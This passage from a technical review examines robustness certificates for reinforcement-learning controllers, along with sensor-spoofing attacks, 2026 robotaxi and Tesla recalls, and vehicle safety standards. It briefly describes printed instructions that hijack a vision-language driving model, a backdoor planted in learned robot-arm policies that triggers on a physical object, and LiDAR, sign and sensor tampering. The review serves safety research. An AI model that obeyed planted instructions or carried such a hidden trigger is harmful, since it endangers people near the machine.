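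Individual papers show better than the surveys where certified methods have been tried. The table covers eleven methods for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each method's certificate allows for some wrong sensor readings. Some methods appear in more than one row.

| Testbed | Number | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Video games and simple control tasks | 8 | Zhang and colleagues; CARRL; CROP; Kumar and colleagues; ReCePS; Sun and colleagues; CAMP; Li, Panda and Xiang |
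| Simulated robots and machine maintenance | 3 | Sun and colleagues; Ahmed; Li, Panda and Xiang |
| Simulated vehicles that receive positions and speeds | 2 | CARRL; CROP |
| Simulated vehicles with a modelled camera or LiDAR | 2 | Akinwande and colleagues; Waite and colleagues |
| Physical vehicles and robots | 0 | None |

The list is not exhaustive, but it is clearly concentrated in games and simple tasks. The F1/10 and Segway tests nearly fit the last row, but the F1/10 test relied on a proof that assumed correct sensor readings, and the Segway test did not use a learned policy.

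### A benchmark with 273 kinds of disturbance

Surveys cannot easily compare methods that researchers tested on different tasks. To address this, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) provides a shared library and a common set of tests. The library contains 17 algorithms, and its table of methods has 15 entries, two of which offer a choice of underlying algorithm. Nine of the entries are designed for changes in the physics, four for wrong observations, and two for misleading visual cues. None of them is a certified method from the table above, although one builds on the training penalty of Zhang and colleagues.

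The 273 test configurations include random errors, deliberate attacks and changes in physical parameters. These disturbances can affect observations, actions, physics or rewards, and can vary over time or occur together. The benchmark also covers delays, which most of the driving experiments left out. Combined disturbances matter in practice because rain, for example, can both blur a camera and make the road slippery. Schott and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which policies trained against only one type of attack remained vulnerable when an attacker altered both observations and actions.

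Chen and colleagues report four main results:

- The robust methods did better than standard ones on average.
- Both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew.
- The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.
- Robust methods that practise in a simulator improved more on their standard counterparts than those that learn from recorded data.

The third result suggests that an algorithm described as robust to sensor errors may handle them no better than one designed for changes in friction, so choosing a method by its description is risky. A certificate avoids this problem because it specifies the errors it covers.

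The most advanced tasks involve simulated humanoid robots and vision-language-action models like RobustVLA. Some factory robots might eventually work this way. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues give driving and semiconductor manufacturing as examples of fields where failures would be serious. They present the library as a way to reduce trial and error before researchers move to hardware, so its results are best read as a guide to which methods are worth testing physically.

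### What a missing method can mean

Researchers who know a field well can still be wrong about what it lacks. Wu, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning, but Schott and colleagues had published one in 2024, and the survey by Demontis and colleagues is older still. A single experiment on a test track would be even easier to miss than a survey.

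A search with stated databases, dates and search terms would be stronger evidence, because others could repeat it and look for gaps, but it would still find only published work. Demontis and colleagues note that most software for autonomous cars is not open source, and a manufacturer may have commercial reasons to keep a controller secret. Three of the four surveys have authors from large companies (Huawei, the aerospace company Safran and the industrial-automation company ABB), so industry knows about this research, but that does not show that any product uses it.

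A certified controller might therefore be running in a factory or a test vehicle without any survey mentioning it. But outsiders could not rely on its guarantee unless the manufacturer disclosed which sensor errors the proof covers and how well the proof's model matches the machine.

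## Tests of sensor tampering on real equipment

Security researchers have falsified sensor signals on cars, small robots and industrial arms. The tests show which false readings tampering can produce, but not how well a robustness certificate holds up against them, because the machines ran ordinary control software or neural networks trained on examples.

### Objects that vanish from a LiDAR scan

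A LiDAR times the reflections of its laser pulses. A false signal can hide real reflections or add reflections from objects that do not exist. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues produced both effects on moving vehicles in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks Against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*.

In the fastest tests, a car with a LiDAR on its roof approached a pedestrian who stood 2 m beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the object detector in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 m away, which is the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time. However, no automated system was controlling the car.

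For a complete test, the researchers used a small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car. When the researchers hid the mock car's reflections, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 km/h. In another test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a nonexistent wall and remained stopped until the false signal ended.

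A second LiDAR varied its pulses so that it could recognize its own reflections. At 60 km/h, the attack still hid the pedestrian in every measurement beyond 40 m, but in only half of those between 20 and 30 m. The detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at this closer range even without interference, so the misses there are weak evidence that the attack worked.

Hiding an object can require few false readings. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), a traffic cone produced about 120 LiDAR points at a distance of 2 m and 70 at 4 m. The attack removed 85 points on average, or more than 80% of the cone's points.

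False points can also disrupt a machine's estimate of its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an indoor test with a LiDAR and a motion sensor, arranged as they might be on a mobile robot. The attack caused severe position errors in nearly 100% of trials with three localization programs. The researchers compared recorded paths, so the test does not show how a robot would have moved in response.

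Whether a false reading causes a crash depends on the rest of the system. According to the review *SoK* (2025), a hidden object leads to a collision if the car relies mainly on its LiDAR and the object is close and stays hidden. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks fooled the detector more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system.

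### Altered signs and production cars

The best evidence on commercial cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four popular models from 2023 and 2024 with stickers designed to hide a STOP sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car's camera. They combined three published attacks with two networks for designing the stickers, and tried each of the six resulting attacks three times on each car and sign.

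| Car | Sign | Car remembers signs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | STOP | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | STOP | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The two successful attacks worked all three times, and the other 28 never worked, so the success rate was 6.7%. The average in the original papers, which had tested the attacks on research networks, was 51.6%.

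Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is an important reason for the difference. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and dropped it only after driving past. An attack therefore has to hide the sign every time the camera could recognize it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden throughout in only 35% of approaches. Memory makes an attack with a fake sign easier, because the camera has to recognize the sign only once.

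Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however. The only car without it resisted every attack, and the only car that failed had it.

The cars drove in bright sunshine at 5 mph, which gave the camera over 20 seconds to recognize a sign from 50 m away. At 60 km/h it would have 3 seconds, which might make hiding a sign easier. With only three trials, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The tests measured whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not whether the car braked.

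A newer attack uses infrared light, which many car cameras detect but people cannot see. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 100% against sign-recognition networks, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The researchers also built a detector for these infrared patterns. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, reached up to 99%. Given the results of Wang and colleagues, the attack's success rates may not apply to a production car's complete system.

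Printed instructions can also mislead driving systems that read text. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) describes tests of this attack on a miniature car controlled by DriveLM, a model that interprets both pictures and language. According to The Decoder, the attack succeeded in over 87% of physical tests with a robot vehicle. Like the painted lines described by Demontis and colleagues, the printed instructions changed the scene rather than altering the sensor's output directly.

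### Industrial arms and motion sensors

In 2017, security researchers reported that they had taken full control of an ABB IRB140, an industrial arm with six joints. When they halved one control setting for the first joint, the arm strayed from its programmed straight line by up to 2 mm, an error that could ruin a precisely machined part. They also made the operator's display show the motors as off when they were on. ABB has since fixed most of the vulnerabilities.

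A certificate against wrong sensor readings would not have covered either change, because the readings were correct. The researchers also prepared false calibration data but did not use it for fear of destroying the arm. That attack would be closer to what such a certificate covers, because it would give the joint angles a constant error. An error of 1° in the base angle of an arm with a reach of 0.8 m puts the tip about 14 mm out of place.

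Attackers can disrupt motion sensors without any access to the controller. In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested 25 devices with these sensors and found that outside interference could influence the movements of 17. In *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks*, Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2022) used sound to disturb a self-balancing scooter. Its wheel was still at first, then turned back and forth for about 14 seconds. When they adjusted the sound in response to the motor's noise, the wheel turned steadily in one direction and reached a high speed.

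A gyroscope measures how fast something is turning, and the controller adds up these readings to estimate an angle. Errors that alternate in direction largely cancel out, but a constant error of 1° per second makes the estimated angle wrong by 14° after 14 seconds.

Touch sensors have a similar weakness. In *Phantom Force* (2026), electromagnetic interference changed both the strength and direction of the force that a tactile sensor reported. The paper also simulates a gripper that holds an object with about 35 N while the sensor reports almost zero. A controller would probably grip harder and might crush the object, but this is a prediction, because the actual force stayed constant in the simulation.

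The newest test on industrial arms examined a fault planted during training. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), policies learned two sorting and packing tasks from human demonstrations. The arms did the wrong task in 36 of 40 runs when a certain physical object was in view, and the right task in 37 of 40 runs when it was absent. Ordinary acceptance tests could easily miss such a fault. A certificate would help only if its perturbation set included images containing that object.

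### Large errors in a few inputs

Most of these attacks produce errors of a different shape from the ones that certificates usually cover.

| Tampering | Readings affected | Size of the error | Within a small-error perturbation set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden traffic cone | Dozens of LiDAR points | Often several metres | No |
| Altered road sign | Pixels on one sign | Up to most of the brightness range | Rarely |
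| False grip force | A few numbers | About 35 N | No |
| Disturbed gyroscope | A few numbers, at many steps | Can be small in each reading | Possibly, but the estimated angle drifts |
| Replayed joint angles | Every joint | However far the arm has moved since the recording | Only if it has barely moved |

The traffic cone example shows how large the mismatch is. If a LiDAR scan has 30,000 points and the cone is 4 m away, with a wall 4 m behind it, the attack removes 60 of the cone's points and the LiDAR reports the wall in their place. Those 60 distances are each wrong by about 4 m, whereas faint noise might make every distance in the scan wrong by 2 cm.

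| | Points changed | Largest error | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 30,000 | 2 cm | 3.5 m |
| Hidden cone | 60 | 4 m | 31 m |

An L∞ certificate for errors of up to 2 cm covers the noise, even though the noise makes every reading wrong. It does not cover the hidden cone, which leaves 99.8% of the readings correct. To cover the cone, a certificate would have to allow errors of up to 4 m at every point, or an L2 error of up to 31 m for one scan and 196 m for 40 scans.

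Limiting the number of altered points is more natural, as with the F1/10 car's missing rays. Randomized ablation, a method from image classification, can provide a certificate of this kind. The controller makes many decisions, each from a random selection of 100 points, and takes the most common action. The attack cannot change a decision made from a selection with no altered points. About 82% of selections miss all 60 altered points, so the attack can change the vote by at most 18 percentage points. If 90% of selections lead to braking for a large wall, at least 72% still do under attack.

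This method needs many readings. If five of the F1/10 car's 21 rays are missing, only 42% of three-ray selections avoid all five, so the attack could change the other 58% of the votes and overturn any majority.

It also cannot protect the cone. When the cone is hidden, the scan matches one of an empty road. A policy that brakes for the cone and drives on when the road is empty must therefore change its action when those 60 points change. No proof method can certify such a policy against this change if the scan is its only input. Certificates for a limited number of altered inputs are better suited to tasks in which many readings describe the same thing, such as estimating a robot's position from long walls.

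Another option is to compare several sensors. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and two of them are correct to within 10 cm. The middle reading is then also correct to within 10 cm, however wrong the third sensor is. A certificate for small errors could then cover the middle reading.

This works only if most of the sensors are correct. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes that an attacker's equipment can falsify data from only one LiDAR at a time, but Sato and colleagues see no great technical difficulty in attacking several. A physical object designed to escape detection can also fool more than one LiDAR at once.

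### Detecting the false sensor and switching it off

Control engineers often respond to tampering by identifying the false sensor and ignoring it. Andersson and Dán (2026) tested this approach in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, using a version of Cartpole with three sensors, each contributing to a different combination of estimates.

| Sensor | Contributes to |
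|---|---|
| Wheel encoder | Cart position and speed |
| Camera | Cart position and pole angle |
| Motion sensor | Cart speed and the pole's rotation speed |

If alarms go off for both position and speed, the encoder is the most likely culprit, because it is the only sensor that contributes to both. The method works as follows:

1. An anomaly detector compares each estimate with a prediction from the equations of motion and raises an alarm if they differ too much.
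2. The controller uses the pattern of alarms to update the probability that each sensor is false.
3. If a probability is in an uncertain middle range, the controller calculates what would happen with and without that sensor's readings. It then applies the push for which the two predictions differ most, as long as both predict a safe result.
4. The next readings show which prediction was better.
5. The controller switches off sensors that are probably false and recalculates the recent estimates without them.

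As a simplified example, suppose a sensor has an 8% chance of being false, and the detector raises an alarm 70% of the time for a false sensor and 5% of the time for a correct one. One alarm then raises the probability that the sensor is false to 55%. The controller version that uses test pushes applies them when this probability is between 50% and 59%, so it would test this sensor before deciding.

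The test push in step 3 is the "active probing". It works only if its effect depends on the machine's state. For example, a push on the cart affects a leaning pole differently from an upright one, so the response helps show which angle is correct.

Andersson and Dán ran 50 10-second simulations for each type of attack. The false encoder readings were 0.5 too high, which is 50 cm for position if the units are metres. That is five times the error assumed in CARRL's Cartpole test.

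They compared two versions of their method, with and without probing, with five alternatives. One had no defence, three gave less weight to suspicious readings, and one ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on predictions. When the encoder gave false readings for half a second, some of the alternatives kept the pole up. In the longer attacks, all five failed every time, even though the one that relied on predictions received a signal when the attack ended. Predictions drift when no correct readings update them, whereas the new method could still use the remaining sensors.

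Both versions of the new method failed much less often, and the one with probing did best, especially when more than one sensor was attacked. Probing also helped the controller rely on a sensor again after an attack. When an attack on the encoder ended but the motion sensor was still giving false readings, the version without probing treated the encoder as unreliable for longer.

These results are promising, but the tests involved no hardware and the controller was conventional. A run counted as a failure only if the pole leaned by more than 90°, compared with 12° in the usual Cartpole task. The false readings had the same fixed size in every run, and the researchers chose the probing range using simulated attacks of fixed size, so an attacker who varied the errors might do better. In the scenario where all three sensors were attacked, the attacks came one at a time, so two sensors were always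 correct.

The method also provides no certificate, because its safety condition applies to the average state and a sensor giving false readings can affect the machine until the controller identifies it. A combined guarantee would have to limit how long identification takes and how much harm can occur in that time, and allow for the noisier estimates that remain after a sensor is switched off. Errors too small to trigger an alarm might fall within an ordinary perturbation set, although small gyroscope errors can still add up.

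Andersson and Dán assume that the attacker cannot change the commands to the motors. *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks* (2024) shows why this assumption matters, using a FANUC industrial arm that draws a smiley face. The attacks aim to shrink, mirror or distort the drawing while the controller receives exactly the same readings as it would without an attack. For example, if an attacker halves every movement and doubles every reported movement, the drawing comes out at half size, but the readings still match the controller's commands.

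A monitoring system that relies only on those commands and readings cannot detect such an attack. Independent evidence can help. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) compares an industrial robot's reported data with images from an overhead camera. If an attacker replays old joint angles, the camera still records where the arm is. To stay hidden, the attacker would also have to falsify the images to match the false joint angles.

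## Failures recorded in deployed vehicles and factories

The failures that companies and US regulators documented in 2026 involved glare, dust, smoke, floodwater and roadworks rather than attackers. Some were perception failures, in which a car did not detect what was in front of it. In a decision failure, the car detects the hazard but still acts badly, so a certificate against wrong sensor readings would not help. It is often unclear from the public documents which kind occurred, and none of them lists a policy trained by reinforcement learning as a cause.

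### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes while a driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and then added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this software in October 2024 after four crashes. It closed the first stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. On the same day, NHTSA opened a more detailed stage in a second document with the same title and widened the investigation from 2.4 million to about 3.2 million vehicles.

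In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who approaches a stopped car at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 90 m to stop. The warning therefore has to come at least 3.2 seconds before the driver would reach the stopped car.

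Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD switched on, but not for mileage in fog or glare, so even a full answer would not show how often the system fails in those conditions.

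The investigation appears to still be open as of early December 2026. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of 24 questions. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes the investigation as continuing after a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so this crash does not yet belong with the other nine.

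### What a certificate for glare would have to cover

To cover the Tesla crashes, the perturbation set would have to contain every picture that glare, fog or dust could produce from the true scene. A per-pixel limit loose enough to allow glare that hides a car would also allow a clear picture of an empty road, which is the same problem as with the hidden traffic cone.

Real glare and fog are easier to handle than that worst case because they are usually visible themselves, so the policy can slow down even though it cannot detect what is behind them. Suppose a system detects every obstacle within a distance R and nothing beyond it. A car that responds after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 72 km/h, so it may drive that fast only if R is at least 50 m. If the software is set for an R of 50 m when the true value is 30 m, the car hits a stationary vehicle at about 51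 km/h.

Closed-loop verification can express this kind of error if the model includes R as a variable and a limit on how far the software can overestimate it. Tesla may already have some of the necessary data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, how that distance changes as these conditions worsen, and how long the system takes to recognize each condition. Tesla's deadline for these questions remained 12 August, but it can ask NHTSA to keep the answers confidential.

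Existing methods could supply parts of the proof. The drawing network of Akinwande and colleagues could include glare if someone trained it to draw glare accurately. Conformal prediction could bound the error in R, but only if the calibration drives took place in similar glare or fog.

A proof for FSD would also have to include the driver, who must notice the warning and take over. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. If the change adds one second to the driver's reaction time, a car at 100 km/h travels another 28 m before braking starts. None of the certificates described so far bounds that delay.

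### A robotaxi in smoke

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the top US auto safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

The recall followed one event on 20 June, which Zoox described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Heavy smoke obscured a fire scene that had no cones around it. An empty Zoox vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it backwards. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event, and released a software update on 15 July.

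Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This suggests a perception failure, although "and respond" could also refer to a bad decision. The form's cause section is blank.

The picture showed the smoke correctly, and the error concerned the fire scene behind it. To cover this error, the perturbation set would have to include, for each possible arrangement of people and vehicles, every picture in which smoke hides them. A policy that always stops before thick smoke is safe for the whole set. It would also stop for harmless steam from a manhole, so requiring such a certificate would slow the service.

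The appearance of smoke is the difficult part to describe. It has no fixed shape and is partly transparent, so a network trained to draw it seems more suitable than the geometric method of Estornell and colleagues. If a car also has LiDAR or radar, the proof would need to model how smoke affects those sensors at the same moment.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a longer series of problems in 2026. The table lists them separately where the public accounts give enough detail.

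| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix | Perception |
| 20 April | A car detected floodwater, slowed down and drove on | Decision |
| 8 May | A car stopped for a police officer, lost sight of the officer and moved off | Lost view, followed by a bad decision |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Perception, decision or both |
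| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven events in closed freeway lanes | Not stated |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes the Phoenix and San Francisco events. Waymo says the cars in Phoenix did not recognize the closure signs. In San Francisco, it says, the software may have wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or it may have failed to recognize the roadworks.

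To cover a missed sign, the perturbation set would have to include scans and images in which the sign is present but the detector does not report it. As with the hidden cone, a proof about the driving policy alone cannot help once the detector has missed the sign. Waymo's remedy included better advance information about planned roadworks, which gives the car a second source. A proof could then assume that at least one of the two sources is correct.

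A car's perception system could locate every traffic cone to within a few centimetres, and the car could still treat the gap between two cones as a free lane. A larger certified radius for the cones' positions would not prevent this, because the error lies in how the car interprets the cones. A closed-loop proof would need a rule that the line through the cones is a boundary.

The remedy also makes a car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. This resembles how CARRL chooses the action with the best worst case, since slowing down is acceptable whether or not the zone is real. Waymo has not described the remedy as a proof. The company began to install the update on 16 June and to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

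The update did not end the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. In another incident, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The July recall report lists 13 events from April and May. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars met in either period, so it is impossible to tell whether the update reduced the failure rate.

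California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones. The department noted that these incidents followed corrective action for earlier ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and had no final software fix by 30 November.

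### Correct readings and missing memory

The flooded road is the clearest failure of decision-making. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that on a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The car observed the water correctly, so the relevant perturbation set contains only that observation. A valid certificate that small errors don't change the action could have guaranteed that the car would enter the water every time.

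A proof would instead have to show that the car never enters water above a certain depth. Closed-loop verification can express this requirement if the model includes water depth and the sensors can measure it. Waymo's first, simpler remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

The event with the police officer led to a collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds, from the filing, that passing traffic hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

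The perturbation set for this case consists of sensor readings in which an object the car has already seen disappears for a limited time. A 12 m truck moving at 5 m/s hides a fixed point for 2.4 seconds, or 24 readings at ten per second. The braking network of Chae and colleagues receives only the last five positions, so after half a second its input would contain no information about the officer.

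Most certificates for single decisions do not cover this error, because each reading may be correct about what the sensor can see. A closed-loop proof can cover it if the modelled state includes the officer's last instruction. If the policy keeps the instruction to stop until it detects a signal to go, the car stays stopped however long the officer is hidden. But the car would also wait if the officer walked away, so it would need another way to end the stop, such as a remote operator.

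Software fixes for specific situations may also fail in slightly different ones. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles that may pass stopped school buses, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations came after Waymo's earlier remedy. A certificate could fail in the same way if it leaves out the variation that matters.

### Attacks on working plants

Less is publicly known about failures in factories than in vehicles. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated cars, but factory operators often don't have to disclose a bad sensor reading if nobody gets hurt. Two attacks are well documented, and neither involved a learned policy.

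Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. The security engineer Ralph Langner analysed its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). One version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it operated the valves. The plant's own control program also received the recorded values, which did not trigger it to intervene.

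Zhang and colleagues' model can represent a replay if the perturbation set for every true state includes the recorded values. But a policy would be safe for the whole set only if it shut the plant down even on normal readings. Stuxnet had also cut the control program off from the valves, so even a policy that noticed the attack could not have stopped it through the usual commands. Protection would require a separate sensor and a separate way to shut the plant down.

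In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate computers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The attackers tried to reprogram them with software now known as Triton. Some controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant, which led to the discovery of the attack.

The Triton malware changed a program rather than a sensor reading, so no perturbation set for sensor errors describes it. The attack matters for safety filters like those on the Segway and the robot arm because their proofs assume that the filter's code stays intact. An attacker who can rewrite that code can remove the protection without falsifying any measurement.

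### Robot accidents

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Such an accident can happen without a sensor error, because an older industrial arm may have no sensor for people and will follow its programmed path when somebody enters its cell. Certifying the robot's policy against observation errors would not prevent this kind of accident, since the robot's observations never include the person.

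A death in South Korea in November 2023 more closely resembled a sensing failure. A robot that moved boxes of peppers onto pallets crushed a technician who was checking it, and early news reports suggested that it had misidentified him as a box. The Associated Press reported that he had approached the robot holding a box, which may have triggered it. Police described the robot as a simple machine without advanced AI.

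If the robot used a sensor that only registers whether something is present, a person and a box would produce the same reading. The perturbation set would have to include the reading for "box" whenever a person stood there, and no policy could pick up every box and never pick up a person. Fixing this would require a different sensor, or a gate that cuts the power when somebody enters, rather than better proofs about the policy.

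One disputed case and a count of deaths are not enough to estimate how often wrong sensor readings harm people in factories. Minor injuries, damaged parts and stopped production lines rarely lead to a public investigation, so the record mostly contains the worst outcomes.

### Where companies use reinforcement learning

Companies have published more about their research on self-driving cars than about the software on the road. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), researchers at Waymo combined imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. In the hardest simulated situations, the combination reduced safety-related events by 38% compared with imitation alone. The paper does not show that Waymo's robotaxis use this policy, and the 2026 recall reports do not describe how Waymo trained the software that failed.

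The Tesla investigation shows a similar gap. NHTSA asks for the training and test data of two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, so at least part of that software appears to have been trained on examples, but that does not make it a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Misclassifying glare could cause a crash however Tesla trained the part that steers.

Robot companies have been more explicit about using reinforcement learning. In November 2025, the Chinese company AgiBot announced that it was using the method on a pilot production line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. In the same month, the US company Physical Intelligence described a vision-language-action model that improved through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Its tasks included assembling cardboard boxes for use in a factory. Both companies emphasized performance. A pilot line or a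 demonstration is still some way from routine production.

The longest-running example is a chemical plant in Japan. In early 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run a distillation process for 35 days. In March 2023, Yokogawa announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had adopted the controller for regular use.

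A plant like this may suit certification better than a car. Its controller uses measurements such as temperature, level and flow instead of images, and engineers usually have equations for the process. The perturbation set is also likely to be fairly simple, covering gauge drift of up to a known amount between calibrations.

The choice of method would still matter. If the controller made one decision a minute, it would make 50,400 decisions in 35 days. With a constant error of only one hundredth of the smoothing noise, the smoothing bound of Kumar and colleagues would then guarantee a success rate of only 80%, down from 99.9% without the error. Closed-loop verification could avoid that decline, but it would need an accurate model of the distillation column and a limit on gauge drift that maintenance staff check.

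## The evidence that safety standards and regulators accept

A sound proof about a distillation column or a car would be only one document in an approval file. In the European Union, an authority must approve a new type of automated car before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall later. Technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, shape much of the evidence in both places.

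### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions such as a broken wire or a failed chip. A camera facing a low sun may be working as designed and still not show the car ahead. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, which come from an incomplete specification or from a sensor or algorithm that isn't good enough.

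Under ISO 21448, engineers classify driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and test widely to find unknown ones. A robustness certificate can help only with known hazards, because engineers must think of an error before they can include it in the perturbation set. The next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was still a working draft in July.

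*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to the parts of a car that use AI. The manufacturer writes an argument for the specific project and supports it with evidence. The document contains no detailed product requirements, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It applies to every AI method, but its detailed guidance on deriving safety requirements is for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. A team with a policy trained by reinforcement learning would have to adapt that guidance.

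### Safety cases and the new UN rules

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, is built around safety cases. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the current edition, which added trucks. The standard lists topics for the safety case to address, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* warns that meeting the standard's requirements may not be sufficient. The standard covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but leaves out most details of information security beyond a general requirement for a security plan. A false LiDAR signal seems to fall between these two categories.

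The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules are in two documents with largely the same technical content, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Countries can write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law and keep their own approval systems, while UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize each other's approvals. Canada expects to update its vehicle standards in the coming years, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft rules to inform the US position and possible domestic action.

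Both documents require the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the required safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the authority can review. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must keep monitoring the vehicles after approval. The rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than earlier vehicle regulations do. The European Union's approval rules for automated driving also cover safety management, traffic scenarios and the credibility of simulations.

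More specific guidance on AI may come from a UN working group, which plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Rules for industrial robots

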